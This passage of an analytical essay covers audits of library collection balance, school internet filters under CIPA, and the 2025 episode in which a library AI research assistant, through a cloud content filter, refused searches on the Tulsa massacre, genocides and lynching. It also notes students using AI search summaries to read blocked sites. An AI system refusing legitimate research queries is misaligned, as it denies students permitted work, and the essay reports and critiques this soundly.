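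Even so, nearly every high school had at least one of the listed books. In the most conservative counties, 94% of high schools held at least one of her LGBTQ titles and 96% held at least one on race or racism. In the same counties, 70% of elementary and middle schools had at least one LGBTQ title. One campaigner could quote the 94% as proof that nothing is wrong and another could quote the gaps as proof of suppression, and both would be using accurate figures from the same catalogues. Holding one book from a list of 100 is a very low bar, while a 4-point difference for each title on that list comes to about four books per school on average.

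In October 2022 Slungaard Mumma searched the high schools again, this time for 65 recent LGBTQ titles for young adults. The sample included 82 schools in 43 districts where someone had challenged books during the previous school year. The finding that drew most attention was that these schools were 0.55 percentage points less likely to have a recent title, which is 55% below the average. Headlines reported the 55%, but the average was only about 1%. If these are the chances of finding any one title on the list, a typical school had fewer than one of the 65 books, and the districts with challenges had about one book fewer for every three schools.

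Paula McAvoy, a professor at North Carolina State University, told Chalkbeat that money might explain the gap as well as fear does, since a school may have to choose between library books and new mathematics textbooks. Slungaard Mumma partly addressed this by accounting for how many older LGBTQ titles each library already had in the spring, so a library that had always been poor or uninterested would not create the gap by itself. A budget cut that summer still could, and so could slow ordering, because she looked only a few months after the challenges. She calls the evidence suggestive, which is fair. The surveys make her reading more plausible, since many librarians report the kind of avoidance she infers from her data.

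### Eleven titles in 348 schools

Slungaard Mumma mainly studied how libraries differ from one another, while Neal McCluskey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined whether they lean politically to one side overall. *Are Public School Libraries Accomplishing Their Mission?* (McCluskey, 2023) describes a search for 11 books about race and American history in 200 randomly chosen school districts, where 348 middle and high schools had catalogues that the public could search.

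| Title | Cato's label | Intended readers | Schools with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stamped: Racism, Antiracism, and You* | Liberal | 12–18 | 135 |
| *Between the World and Me* | Liberal | Adults | 63 |
| *Rush Revere* (any of five books) | Conservative | 8–12 | 35 |
| *Stamped from the Beginning* | Liberal | Adults | 28 |
| *Stamped (For Kids)* | Liberal | 8–12 | 26 |
| *Woke Racism* | Conservative | Adults | 1 |
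| *Cynical Theories* | Conservative | Adults | 1 |

The *Stamped* books, by Ibram X. Kendi and co-authors, trace the history of racist ideas, and *Between the World and Me* is Ta-Nehisi Coates's letter to his son about racism. The radio host Rush Limbaugh wrote the *Rush Revere* stories about American history. *Woke Racism*, by John McWhorter, and *Cynical Theories*, by Helen Pluckrose and James Lindsay, attack the kind of argument Kendi makes.

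Just over half of the schools had none of these books. Of the rest, 133 had only liberal titles, 16 had only conservative ones and 21 had both. McCluskey concludes that librarians and the review journals they rely on probably have a liberal bias, though he thinks other causes contributed.

The totals are stronger evidence of a political lean than the small number of schools with both kinds of title. In the sample, 154 schools had a liberal title and only 37 had a conservative one. If having one had nothing to do with having the other, about 16 schools would have had both, slightly fewer than the 21 that did. A short list of titles will make most libraries look unbalanced, even if the librarian is fair.

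Those totals depend heavily on one book. *Stamped: Racism, Antiracism, and You* is the only title on the list written for teenagers, so the search of middle and high schools included no comparable conservative book. Its publisher also offered school libraries free digital and audio copies in 2021 and provides a guide for teachers. The Cato Institute concedes in its summary that its staff may have overlooked suitable conservative books, and that they left out most fiction, which causes most of the disputes.

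Without that one book, between 63 and 117 schools would still have had a liberal title, depending on how many had more than one of the other three, against 37 with a conservative one. The lean would shrink from about 4 to 1 to between 1.7 and 3.2 to 1. McCluskey's best comparison is between two books for adults. *Stamped from the Beginning*, at 590 pages, was in 28 schools, while *Woke Racism* was in one, although it was much shorter, sold better on Amazon at the time, and had a good review in *Kirkus Reviews*, a journal that librarians consult. *Stamped from the Beginning* had been out for five more years, which would explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

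Librarians may not be the main cause, because they buy largely from reviews. Harmeyer cites a study by Judy Serebnick which found that significantly more libraries held potentially controversial books when those books had more reviews. McCluskey looked up his titles in *Booklist*, *Kirkus* and *School Library Journal*, and found that they had praised nearly all the liberal books and ignored or panned most of the conservative ones. CCBC's *Claims That Reviews Reflect “Liberal” Bias*, advice for librarians from a children's book centre at the University of Wisconsin, replies that it is not bias to review a book favourably when some people object to its subject. That is true, but the complaint is also that other books get no review. A librarian with no political preference who followed these journals faithfully would build a collection that leans left on this subject.

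McCluskey found that 31% of schools in closely divided counties had none of the 11 books, compared with 46% in counties that Biden won and 56% in counties that Trump won. These figures do not fit a simple explanation based on fear either, because schools in closely divided counties should have the most to lose from a controversial book.

James Fishback got similar results in an opinion piece for The Free Press, after searching the catalogues of 35 of the largest school districts. Kendi's *How to Be an Antiracist* was in 42% of the districts and *Woke Racism* in one. But he picked the titles himself, and the two sides are badly matched. His progressive list includes *The Communist Manifesto*, which history classes read whatever their politics, while his conservative list relies on recent books by politicians and commentators. He also counted a district as having a book if any of its schools,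 sometimes hundreds, had a single copy. His high percentages are therefore nearly meaningless for an individual student, but a count of zero is stronger evidence. By his count, none of the nearly 5,000 schools had a book critical of current ideas about transgender identity, although Abigail Shrier's *Irreversible Damage* and Helen Joyce's *Trans* had both been best-sellers.

### What would count as balance

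Researchers can have other people label the books they choose. For his study of California libraries, Harmeyer picked eight books about abortion and asked ten judges, five active or outspoken on each side of the issue, to rate each book on a seven-point scale from very pro-life to very pro-choice. Their ratings classed four books as pro-choice, three as pro-life and one as neutral. In November 1992 he used a shared catalogue to check which academic and public libraries in the state held them.

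He found 418 holdings of the pro-choice books and 148 of the pro-life books, which he reported as a ratio of about three to one. Since there were four pro-choice titles and only three pro-life ones, it is fairer to compare the averages per title, which were 105 and 49, or about two to one. Libraries at religious colleges leaned slightly the other way, with 22 pro-life holdings and 15 pro-choice ones. The neutral book was in only 14 libraries. It was also recent and the only one of the eight without a review, which again suggests that reviews matter a lot.

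Even if both camps agree on the labels, someone still has to decide how many books each side should have. McCluskey's test requires at least one title from each side, so a library with 50 books for a policy and one against it would pass. A stricter test requires equal numbers, but authors may have written far more on one side. A library could instead buy in proportion to what publishers issue, but its collection would then reproduce any political lean in publishing.

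Another standard for balance is whether a collection matches its community's preferences. By that standard, the gaps that Slungaard Mumma found between liberal and conservative areas show that librarians are doing their job, and she says it is unsurprising that they fit their choices to local preferences. McAvoy instead wants schools to offer ideas that students do not meet at home. A collection that meets one of these standards can fail the other, so an auditor has to choose between them before counting books.

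None of this works for questions of plain fact. *Balance or Indoctrination*, an article in a Canadian school library journal, argues that a collection can offer different approaches to an issue without including works that deny the basic facts. But people disagree about which disputes are factual, and those who lose that argument will call the collection biased.

Companies now sell automated "diversity audits", which count how many of a library's books concern particular groups of people, such as Black, Muslim or disabled people, but do not measure political opinions. In a survey for *Algorithms in the Stacks* (Walsh, Rey and colleagues, 2025), 68% of the 99 public library workers who responded said their library had done a diversity audit, by hand or with a company's tool. The software mostly matches a library's catalogue against subject headings and the company's own lists. It classed *What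 Really Happened in Wuhan*, a critical book about the origins of COVID-19, as "Asian Interest". Subject headings can also omit relevant topics. For example, one library's headings for Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* do not include Islam.

The companies that sell these audits also sell books, and they recommend their own titles to fill the gaps they report. Half of the survey's respondents were somewhat or very concerned about this conflict of interest. One unconcerned respondent said that their supplier, collectionHQ, did not sell books, and did not know that one of the country's largest book distributors owned it. Ingram, another distributor, audits only English-language print books that it sells, so its audits leave out a library's other holdings. Anyone who buys an audit of an AI system's documents from the company that licenses them is likely to face similar problems.

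### The same audit for an AI system's documents

Suppose a city library offers an AI assistant that answers from a licensed collection of articles and reports. An auditor wants to know how the assistant handles the disputed question of whether cities should cap rents. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor starts outside the collection, because a list drawn from it would leave out whatever the collection lacks. Supporters and opponents of rent caps each name the serious publications on their own side. Judges from both sides then rate every text, as in Harmeyer's study, and the auditor drops those on which they disagree. This leaves 100 texts, 60 for rent caps and 40 against. Before searching the collection for them, the auditor defines balance in writing as holding about the same share of each side's texts.

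| | For rent caps | Against rent caps |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles held | 28 of 40 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Think-tank and industry reports held | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| All texts held | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The collection holds three times as many texts for rent caps as against them, partly because people have written more texts for them. A better comparison is the share of each side's listed texts that the collection holds, which is 50% for rent caps and 25% against. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred audits. If the list had only ten texts, the same percentages would mean three of six and one of four, which are too few for the auditor to conclude anything.

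The table also shows that the gap comes from the supplier's preference for journals. The collection holds 70% of each side's journal articles but only 10% of each side's reports. Nobody rejected a text for its opinion, but in this example the opponents of rent caps publish mostly in reports, so a rule about quality also excludes a larger share of their texts. Whether to relax the rule depends on how good the reports are, which the audit doesn't measure, so someone has to read them.

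A library audit can check only the collection because readers can browse the shelves themselves, but an audit of an AI assistant also has to test the search that selects passages for the model. The auditor asks 20 neutrally worded questions about rent caps and records the five passages that reach the model each time. Of the 100 passages, 86 support rent caps and 14 oppose them. For 12 of the questions, all five passages are in favour. If the search had picked passages at random from a collection split three to one in favour, this would have happened about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), or for about five questions.

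The search step is therefore adding its own tilt, and vocabulary is one likely cause. If supporters tend to write "rent stabilisation" and opponents "rent control", a question that uses one of these terms will match that side's passages more closely. The auditor can test this by asking the same 20 questions in each side's terms.

The model describes both positions in 6 of its 20 answers. All six are among the eight questions for which it received passages from both sides. The collection contains ten texts against rent caps, and random picks from the same documents would have given the model both sides for about 15 questions. The library should therefore adjust the search before it pays for more documents.

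McCluskey's staff could do most of their work from a desk because 85% of the schools had access to a library with a public catalogue. An outsider who audits an AI assistant needs the list of documents and a record of the passages behind each answer, and only the operator can supply them. Without them, the auditor can still ask the assistant about each of the 100 texts by title. But if the assistant returns nothing about a text, that text may be missing from the collection, the search may have ranked it too low, or a content filter may have blocked the question.

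## Internet filters and research databases in American schools and libraries

Librarians choose what goes on their shelves, but when American libraries connected to the internet, they received almost the whole web at once and could only choose what to remove. By 2000, 95% of them offered public internet access. According to the main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), library users of all ages regularly searched for pornography, and some left it on the screen for others to see. Congress responded by passing the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) in 2000.

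### What the law requires and how a filter works

Under CIPA, schools and libraries that want discounted internet access through the federal E-Rate programme must certify that they have an internet safety policy and a filter. According to the Federal Communications Commission's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, the filter must block pictures that are obscene or are child pornography and, on computers that minors use, pictures that are "harmful to minors". The requirement does not cover text. The school or library must hold at least one public hearing before it adopts the policy, and schools must also monitor what minors do online. Staff may switch the filter off for an adult who is doing "bona fide research" or has another lawful purpose. A library that takes the discount for one computer must filter all its computers.

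Most schools and libraries buy their filters from companies that sort web addresses into categories such as pornography, violence or games. Software does most of the sorting by looking for words on each page. The customer chooses which categories to block and can make exceptions for particular sites. When someone requests a page, the filter looks up its address and, if the category is blocked, shows a notice instead of the page. Some filters also check the words people type into a search engine. The school filter in Albuquerque blocked an eighth grader's search for "suicide prevention" and a third grader's search for "latina", according to *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*.

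This method never matched the law very well. CIPA covers only pictures, but in 2003 the filtering companies' software could read only text, so it could miss a page of explicit photographs without captions. EFF, a digital rights group, cites a trial court's finding that no filter's categories exactly matched the legal definitions. The companies also keep their lists of blocked addresses secret, even from the libraries that pay for them.

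### The right to have a site unblocked

The American Library Association and others sued to stop the government from applying CIPA to libraries. They won at trial, but in June 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. Only four of the six justices in the majority joined the main opinion, written by Chief Justice William Rehnquist.

Rehnquist treated filtering as an ordinary decision about what to collect. Most libraries already declined to buy pornography in print, and he saw no reason to judge them differently for blocking it online. He accepted that a library could instead offer only websites its staff had reviewed, but said this would exclude an enormous amount of valuable information that they had no time to check. He therefore considered it reasonable to block whole categories. Limiting a chatbot to a curated corpus is similar to the option Rehnquist thought would exclude too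 much.

The year before, Pinnell-Stevens had used Asheim's distinction to reach the opposite conclusion in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*. Librarians who select a book have looked at it or at a review, whereas a library with a filter cannot see the list of what it has rejected. The filter is also meant to keep things out, which Asheim considered the censor's approach. This describes fairly how filters work, but it offers no practical way to keep pornography off a library's screens.

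Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer supplied the other two votes, and both relied on an adult's ability to get past the filter. Kennedy wrote that if a librarian will unblock a site or switch off the filter for an adult "without significant delay, there is little to this case". The government had assured the Court that librarians could do so and that users would not have to give a reason. Kennedy added that people could bring a new case if some libraries could not unblock sites, or if filters burdened adults in another substantial way.

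Breyer wanted a stricter test than Rehnquist's because the law directly restricts what the public can receive. He asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the benefit. Filters blocked some legitimate pages and missed some obscene ones, but nobody had shown a clearly better alternative. He thought asking a librarian to unblock a site was no more of a burden than asking for a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan.

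The dissenters doubted that the safeguard would work. Justice David Souter pointed out that, under the statute, a library "may" unblock a site but does not have to. The trial court had found that unblocking could take days, especially in small branches. Souter would have upheld the law if it had affected only children, or if adults could have used an unfiltered computer simply by asking.

Justice John Paul Stevens raised the more basic objection that people are unlikely to know what a filter is hiding, so they can't tell whether it is worth asking for its removal. He compared the law to a rule requiring libraries to keep much of their stock in unmarked, locked rooms. Llano County later did something similar by keeping uncatalogued books behind the counter.

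Stevens was right that any remedy that depends on a request is weak. A filter is slightly better than an empty shelf, because someone who follows a link to a blocked page at least sees a notice, though the notice doesn't reveal what was on the page.

### What stricter settings gained and cost

Six months before the ruling, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, in which Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured how much filters block by mistake. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, conducted the study with researchers at the University of Michigan.

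To imitate teenagers, the researchers ran 24 searches for health information and six for pornography. They classified 2,467 of the 3,987 results as health information, 516 as pornography and the rest as neither. They added a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers, then tested six filters common in schools and libraries, and one for home use, at two or three levels of strictness.

The table converts their average rates into the number of sites blocked out of 1,000 of each kind.

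| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked | Extra health sites lost per extra pornographic site blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 870 | 14 | |
| Moderate | 900 | 50 | about 1 |
| Most restrictive | 910 | 240 | about 19 |

The choice of setting mattered much more than the choice of product. The loosest setting, meant to block only pornography, provided most of the protection available. The moderate setting blocked another 30 pornographic sites, but also another 36 health sites. The strictest setting blocked only ten more pornographic sites than the moderate one, and 190 more health sites, or about 19 for each pornographic site. That ratio is rough because the published percentages are rounded, but the number of health sites blocked for each additional pornographic site clearly rises steeply.

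The number of health sites a filter blocks also depends on what people look for. Suppose students try to open ten health sites for every pornographic one. For every 1,000 attempts at pornography, the loosest setting would then block 870 pornographic sites and 140 health sites, while the strictest would block 910 pornographic sites and 2,400 health sites.

At their loosest setting, filters blocked about 10% of the health sites for some search terms related to sexual health, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". This was seven times the overall rate for that setting. A teenager searching for these terms was therefore more likely to be blocked than one looking up diabetes and, out of embarrassment, probably less likely to ask a librarian to unblock the site.

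KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concludes that filters can block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, as long as they aren't set at their strictest. Few institutions seem to have chosen the loosest setting. Only one of the 20 school districts and library systems in a survey used it, according to *Study*, an InternetNews report from the time. Paul Resnick, one of the researchers, called for an open process for choosing the settings, according to PBS (2002). The public hearing that CIPA requires does not guarantee this, since a board can adopt a safety policy without discussing which categories the filter will block.

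### Filters in schools now

The 2003 case concerned libraries, and its safeguard was for adults, but most people who use a school's internet connection are children. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports a national survey from summer 2024 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation. Of 1,006 teachers, 97% said their school used a filter. Among teachers and high school students at schools with filters, about 70% of each group said the filter had kept students from material they needed for an assignment.

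In a Spanish class in northern California, the school's filter blocked all the links to the broadcaster Telemundo that the teacher had chosen for an assignment. Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in the class, told The Markup that students should have a right to know "what we're being protected from" (*Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive’ Than Expected, New Data Shows*, 2025).

The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) used internet filter records from 16 school districts, out of 26 that its journalists had asked. The filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in about a month. In the 13 districts that supplied categories, pornography was never among the ten most frequently blocked. Games, social media, advertisements and entertainment were blocked far more often. One Georgia district's filter had blocked videos about Picasso and a physics lesson.

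The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) explains that the journalists began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books, so the sample is not typical. The total includes single advertisements and images that a student might not miss, as well as blocks that affected only visitors on stricter guest settings. Pornography's low rank does not show that the filters are unnecessary, because students who expect a block may not try to view it.

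A filter category can also make a collection one-sided. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked a category called "human sexuality", which included support sites for LGBTQ+ people. Its middle school students could not open the website of the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ teenagers, but they could read that of Focus on the Family, a Christian group that opposes LGBTQ+ causes. Blocking the category was enough to produce this result, without any need to compare the two groups' opinions. A Missouri court had ruled against another district for the same pattern more than ten years earlier.

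In ten of the 16 districts, students had no way to appeal a block. Three more let them ask through a teacher, and three accepted appeals from students directly. Even a successful appeal can take a long time. Cameron Samuels, a student in Katy, Texas, first found LGBTQ+ sites blocked in ninth grade and challenged the whole category as a senior. Administrators refused, but the school board overruled them and unblocked the category for high school students, but not for younger ones.

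The financial incentives favour strict settings. A district can lose its internet subsidy for filtering too little, but CIPA sets no penalty for filtering too much. Officials in Rockwood and in Manatee County, Florida, described a policy of blocking a category unless they saw an educational purpose for it, which is the reverse of the approach Asheim recommended.

There is still a good case for filtering in schools. In 2003, all nine Supreme Court justices, including the three dissenters, accepted that protecting children from pornography was a legitimate aim. About four in five of the parents and students surveyed by Laird and colleagues agreed that schools should block explicit content. However, 62% of the high school students in the survey had used a workaround, and Laird has asked whether filters do more harm than good. A filter that older students can evade may still stop younger children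 from coming across pornography by accident. The evidence supports a filter that blocks pornography and little else, with a quick way for students to report mistakes.

### AI tools on school computers

A filter that checks addresses has no good way to handle an AI system that brings material from many sites to one address. Gaggle, a company that sells school filters, warns that students use the AI Mode in Google Search to read summaries of blocked websites without visiting them. Gaggle is advertising its own remedy, but the problem follows from how address filters work, since the student visits only Google.

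Some vendors now filter students' conversations with AI. Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* reports on student use of AI in 1,454 districts during the winter of 2025–26. In 486,744 of the conversations, about 22%, the software deflected at least one request under rules the district had set. Securly presents these figures as a sign of how students use AI, but they also depend on how strict the districts' rules were. Nobody can tell how many of the affected conversations were harmless without a check like Richardson's, in which people classified the content themselves.

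Other districts have tried to block AI altogether. Los Angeles and New York City, the country's two largest, blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their position within the year. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the new restrictions both announced in September 2026. New York banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade and allowed high school students a few approved ones. Los Angeles suspended generative AI on its devices for a year for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

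Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, explains why such bans are hard to enforce. Google puts AI summaries above its search results by default, and Los Angeles could only tell students not to interact with them. Some tools that translate for English learners or read text aloud also use generative AI, so a complete block would take away help that some students need. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, replies that these difficulties are no reason to give up, and that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Clancy may be right about large districts, which buy enough to have some influence over suppliers.

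The law behind school filters may change too. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission began a review, set out in *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), that includes a section on re-examining CIPA. Meltzer's *Trump’s support for AI in schools could be undercut* (2026) reports that the commission is considering whether to end E-Rate or make schools limit screen time in return for the money. If it ended the programme, schools would also lose a major financial reason to filter.

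### When the vetted alternative came under attack

Schools have also long been able to limit what students find online by subscribing to research databases, which are searchable collections of articles from magazines, newspapers, journals and reference books. Publishers and librarians recommend them as safer and more reliable for homework than the open web. EBSCO, one of the largest suppliers, sells versions for different ages.

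In 2016 parents in the Cherry Creek district near Denver complained that students could find sexual material in EBSCO's databases. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, took up the complaint and put EBSCO on its "Dirty Dozen" list in 2017. In 2018 a Colorado parents' group sued EBSCO and the consortium that helped libraries subscribe, accusing them of supplying pornography to children. The group dropped the case a few months later. Utah's education network also cut off schools' access to EBSCO for several weeks that year and restored it after a review.

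The two sides disagreed about how a student would reach the disputed items. Campaigners said that innocent searches could bring up sexual articles, and that links in some articles led to pornographic websites. Defenders of the databases replied that most of the examples came from mainstream magazines and took deliberate searching to find. These claims are compatible. An adult looking for the worst article in a collection of millions will probably find one, but this is weak evidence of how often a child would come across it during homework. A fairer test would be to run a large sample of ordinary student searches and count the results, as Richardson and colleagues did for filters.

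Some such articles are likely to end up in these databases because suppliers generally license whole magazines and do not choose each article. A men's health magazine may belong in a collection for its articles on exercise and diet, but its sex advice comes with them. A reader who took the magazine off a library shelf would see an article of sex advice alongside the others, while a search engine can put it at the top of a list by itself, much as a retrieval system does with a chunk of a document.

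EBSCO denied selling pornography to schools, adjusted its school products, and pointed out that schools could remove titles they did not want. This was a sensible response to real mistakes, but removing a whole magazine also removes its useful articles.

Several states then passed laws aimed at the suppliers. Oklahoma's 2022 law requires companies that provide databases to schools to have technology that blocks obscene material, and schools must withhold payment from companies that do not comply. Mississippi passed a similar law in 2023 that also covers public libraries. Some libraries there responded by restricting minors' use of Hoopla, a service that lends e-books, audiobooks and films, so minors lost access to thousands of titles that nobody had called obscene.

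## Library search assistants that would not answer questions about atrocities

University libraries subscribe to dozens of databases, such as EBSCO's, and most offer a single search box, called a discovery service, that covers them all. Two of the four main discovery services, Primo and Summon, are made by Ex Libris, which is owned by the research supplier Clarivate. Both search the Central Discovery Index, a catalogue of about five billion records. In *Primo Research Assistant launches* (2024), Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University who tests academic search tools, estimated that roughly 20% of academic libraries in countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada use Primo or Summon.

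Ex Libris added an AI tool called Research Assistant to Primo in September 2024 and to Summon in March 2025, at no extra charge. A student types a question in ordinary words and gets a short overview with five sources. In *Summon Research Assistant is now live* (2025), Ex Libris promised that the tool would offer only content vetted by libraries and the company. Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler report in *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant* (2025) that by October 2025, more than 600 institutions had switched it on in Primo or Summon, and their users ran over 90,000 searches a week.

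### The errors of March 2025

Within a week of the Summon launch, librarians on a mailing list reported that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" returned only an error message. In 1921 a white mob destroyed the prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, and historians have written about the attack at length.

Jay Singley, who runs the circulation desk at a North Carolina school for high school students that belongs to the state university system, then tried other sensitive subjects in March and April. Singley, in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*, published the results on 21 July 2025. Thirteen more searches had failed:

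- **Genocide and war:** "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "Genocide in Palestine", "Genocides across the world", "History of genocides" and "Gaza war"
- **American history and politics:** "lynching", two longer phrases about lynching in the United States, and "january 6", the date of the 2021 attack on the Capitol
- **The pandemic:** "covid", "covid data" and "COVID-19"

Singley also asked about *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli directors. Searches for most of the directors gave the same error, while a search for one of them returned partial and inaccurate results, including several guesses about the film's subject. Singley wondered whether a filter caused this or whether the index had little about the film. The second is quite possible, because the assistant does not search news articles, where most writing about a recent film appears.

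### How a filter stopped the search

Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Summon Research Assistant* describes how the tool works. A language model first rewrites the student's question as several keyword phrases joined by OR. "Is there an open access citation advantage" might produce phrases such as "impact of open access on citations". The system searches the index with these phrases, re-ranks up to 30 of the top results, and picks five. The model then writes the overview from the abstracts of those five.

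The model has to turn a student's question into keyword phrases before the assistant can search the index. Clarivate used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has its own content filter. If that filter blocked "Rwandan genocide", the model wrote no phrases and the search never ran, so the student got neither an overview nor a list of sources. As McKissock (2025) points out in *When AI Shadowbans Research*, the material was still in the library's catalogue, and the ordinary search box could find it without a language model.

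Microsoft's default settings probably explain much of Singley's list. They apply a medium threshold to every customer's system and sometimes block legitimate requests, according to Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support site. A bare phrase such as "Rwandan genocide" refers to extreme violence, with little context to show that the student is asking about history. The presence of COVID-19 on the list is harder to explain, since it has nothing to do with hate, sex, violence or self-harm.

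Ex Libris told librarians that the Tulsa errors were due to "safeguard policies enforced by our AI service provider", which Primo and Summon did not control. It suggested rephrasing the search and gave "tulsa black wall street" as an example that worked. That advice helps only students who already know the district's nickname. The filter was also crude, since it blocked one name for the subject and allowed another.

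The reply did not name the provider. Librarians asked who it was, what its policies were, which searches it blocked and whether a library could change the settings. Singley wrote in July that they had received no full answer. Tay identified the source as Azure's filter in a post on 28 July. *Guardrails don’t fit with scholarship*, written by a librarian, quotes that post and reports no such blocking in Microsoft's own Copilot Chat, the research tool Scite, or two other AI-enhanced library products. One of those two, ProQuest One Business, also belongs to Clarivate.

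The claim about control was at best narrowly true. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains how customers can configure the severity levels and tells them to do their own testing. Primo and Summon may have had no filter settings of their own, but Clarivate runs the AI platform that both use and later changed the settings there. A few searches on history topics before the launch would probably have revealed the problem.

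### The new settings and one retest

McKissock reported on 8 September 2025 that new filter settings had solved the problem. Clarivate wrote on 17 September that the earlier settings had suited its AI tools when they first appeared in May 2024, but that as use grew, people sometimes got errors on sensitive subjects. Searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, while requests for instructions on building weapons remained blocked. The growth in use only meant that more people could notice the errors, since it cannot have made the filter stricter.

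A week later, on 24 September, the library at Winona State University in Minnesota tried some of the searches in Primo. The table compares the results, from the university's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research*, with Singley's from Summon. The last column shows whether each query meets the minimum of two words and ten characters given in the 2026 version of Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*.

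| Search | Singley, spring 2025 | Winona State, September 2025 | Long enough under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Error | Error | No |
| Gaza War | Error | Error | No (8 characters) |
| genocide in Palestine | Error | Overview | Yes |
| War in Gaza | | Overview | Yes |
| How many people have died of COVID 19? | | Overview | Yes |

The rule accounts for all of Winona State's results. A query that is too short produces the same message as a blocked one, "We couldn't generate an answer for your question", so the two remaining errors may have been unrelated to the subject.

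This also casts some doubt on the original list. Five of Singley's 13 searches ("lynching", "covid", "COVID-19", "january 6" and "Gaza war") would fail the length rule today. An earlier version of the instructions does not mention the rule, so it may not have applied in spring 2025. Even if it did, eight searches on the list were long enough, as were the two about Tulsa. Ex Libris confirmed that a filter had stopped the Tulsa searches, and Clarivate later confirmed that it had blocked searches on genocide. The evidence that COVID-19 searches were censored, deliberately or accidentally, is much weaker.

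Winona State's examples do not include Tulsa, Rwanda, Armenia or lynching. For those subjects, the evidence of a fix is Clarivate's general statement and the library's remark that many of the troublesome searches now worked.

### Does a scholarly search tool need a filter?

Clarivate argues that some filtering is unavoidable because every company that builds on a large language model has to deal with the provider's filters, regulation and a duty to prevent harm. It says filter settings can be so strict that they damage research or so loose that they invite abuse. It wants suppliers and libraries to jointly press the providers for rules that suit scholarship.

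Clarivate's own description of the product weakens this argument a little. Clarivate instructs the model to rely only on scholarly sources and to turn away questions such as which electric car to buy, and says these measures greatly reduce the risk of problematic content. The model could still write something harmful from its parametric knowledge, which is a reason to check the overview before a student sees it. There is less reason to check the question so strictly, because the model's first task is only to turn it into a search. If the filter blocks the question, the system could send the student's own words to the index and show the results without an overview, which would reveal nothing beyond what the ordinary search box already shows.

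Checking only the overview would not remove every mistake. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a customer at a forensic engineering firm describes an AI tool that fails on searches for forklift accidents because Azure's violence filter reacts to factual descriptions in the firm's own case files. An abstract about a lynching could trigger the filter in the same way, however neutral the question. But a student whose overview was blocked at this stage could still have the five sources.

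The University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* warns students that the tool may filter out controversial topics and shows what the failure looks like. It tells them to try a new, more detailed question or, if the tool offers a link, to continue in the main search.

### How many students met the error

Nobody outside Clarivate can say how often the filter stopped a legitimate question. Singley's post lists the searches that failed, but not how many were tried or which ones worked, and it includes no neutral searches for comparison. If "malaria data" had failed too, the subject would not have been the cause of the "covid data" failure. Repeating each search would also have helped, because Ex Libris warns that the assistant can answer the same question differently each time.

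A library cannot easily fill this gap from its own records. Ex Libris gives Primo libraries statistics on about 20 kinds of action, such as asking a question, opening a source or clicking a thumbs-down icon, but none of them counts failed questions. The student may have no record either, because according to the newer instructions, the student's search history omits questions that are too short or lack context.

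The best early figures come from Primo's trial period. Tay reports that users gave a thumbs down to 276 of 4,997 queries, and that 40% of those complaints, or about 110, were that the tool had not answered the question. These figures are not much help because they don't separate blocked questions from poor searches.

A problem like this can go unnoticed because it is spread across many libraries. If the filter wrongly stopped one search in every 1,000, a hypothetical rate, it would stop about 4,700 a year at 90,000 searches a week. The average library would have one about every seven weeks, and would hear of it only if the student complained.

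Singley is nearly certain that students would not complain. They would take the message to mean "your topic is not worthy of pursuing", Singley writes, and would change topics without telling a librarian or teacher. That is plausible, especially for teenagers with a deadline, but Singley tested a preview version hidden from students and so could not observe what they did. Some might have tried the ordinary search box and found plenty of material. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay says he is not yet sure how serious the problem is, and suspects that his post about it became so popular partly because criticism of AI spreads further than careful writing.

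### What the assistant never searches

Gaps in the collection produce no error message, because the assistant writes its overview from whatever it finds.

Ex Libris excludes news, records with too little description or no usable abstract, papers marked as retracted, and most subscription databases that only index and summarise other publications. At launch it also excluded everything from six suppliers: Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers; JSTOR, a major archive of scholarly journals; the American Psychological Association (APA); DataCite; Kogan Page; and Condé Nast. The exclusion applies even when a library gets these suppliers' articles through another company. Kogan Page was off the list by 2025, and the APA by 2026.

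These rules can skew the results even though they ignore a text's opinions and quality. Historians rely on books and older articles, which often have no abstract. A student who asks about the Armenian genocide will get five sources and a fluent overview, without being told that it doesn't draw on JSTOR's journals.

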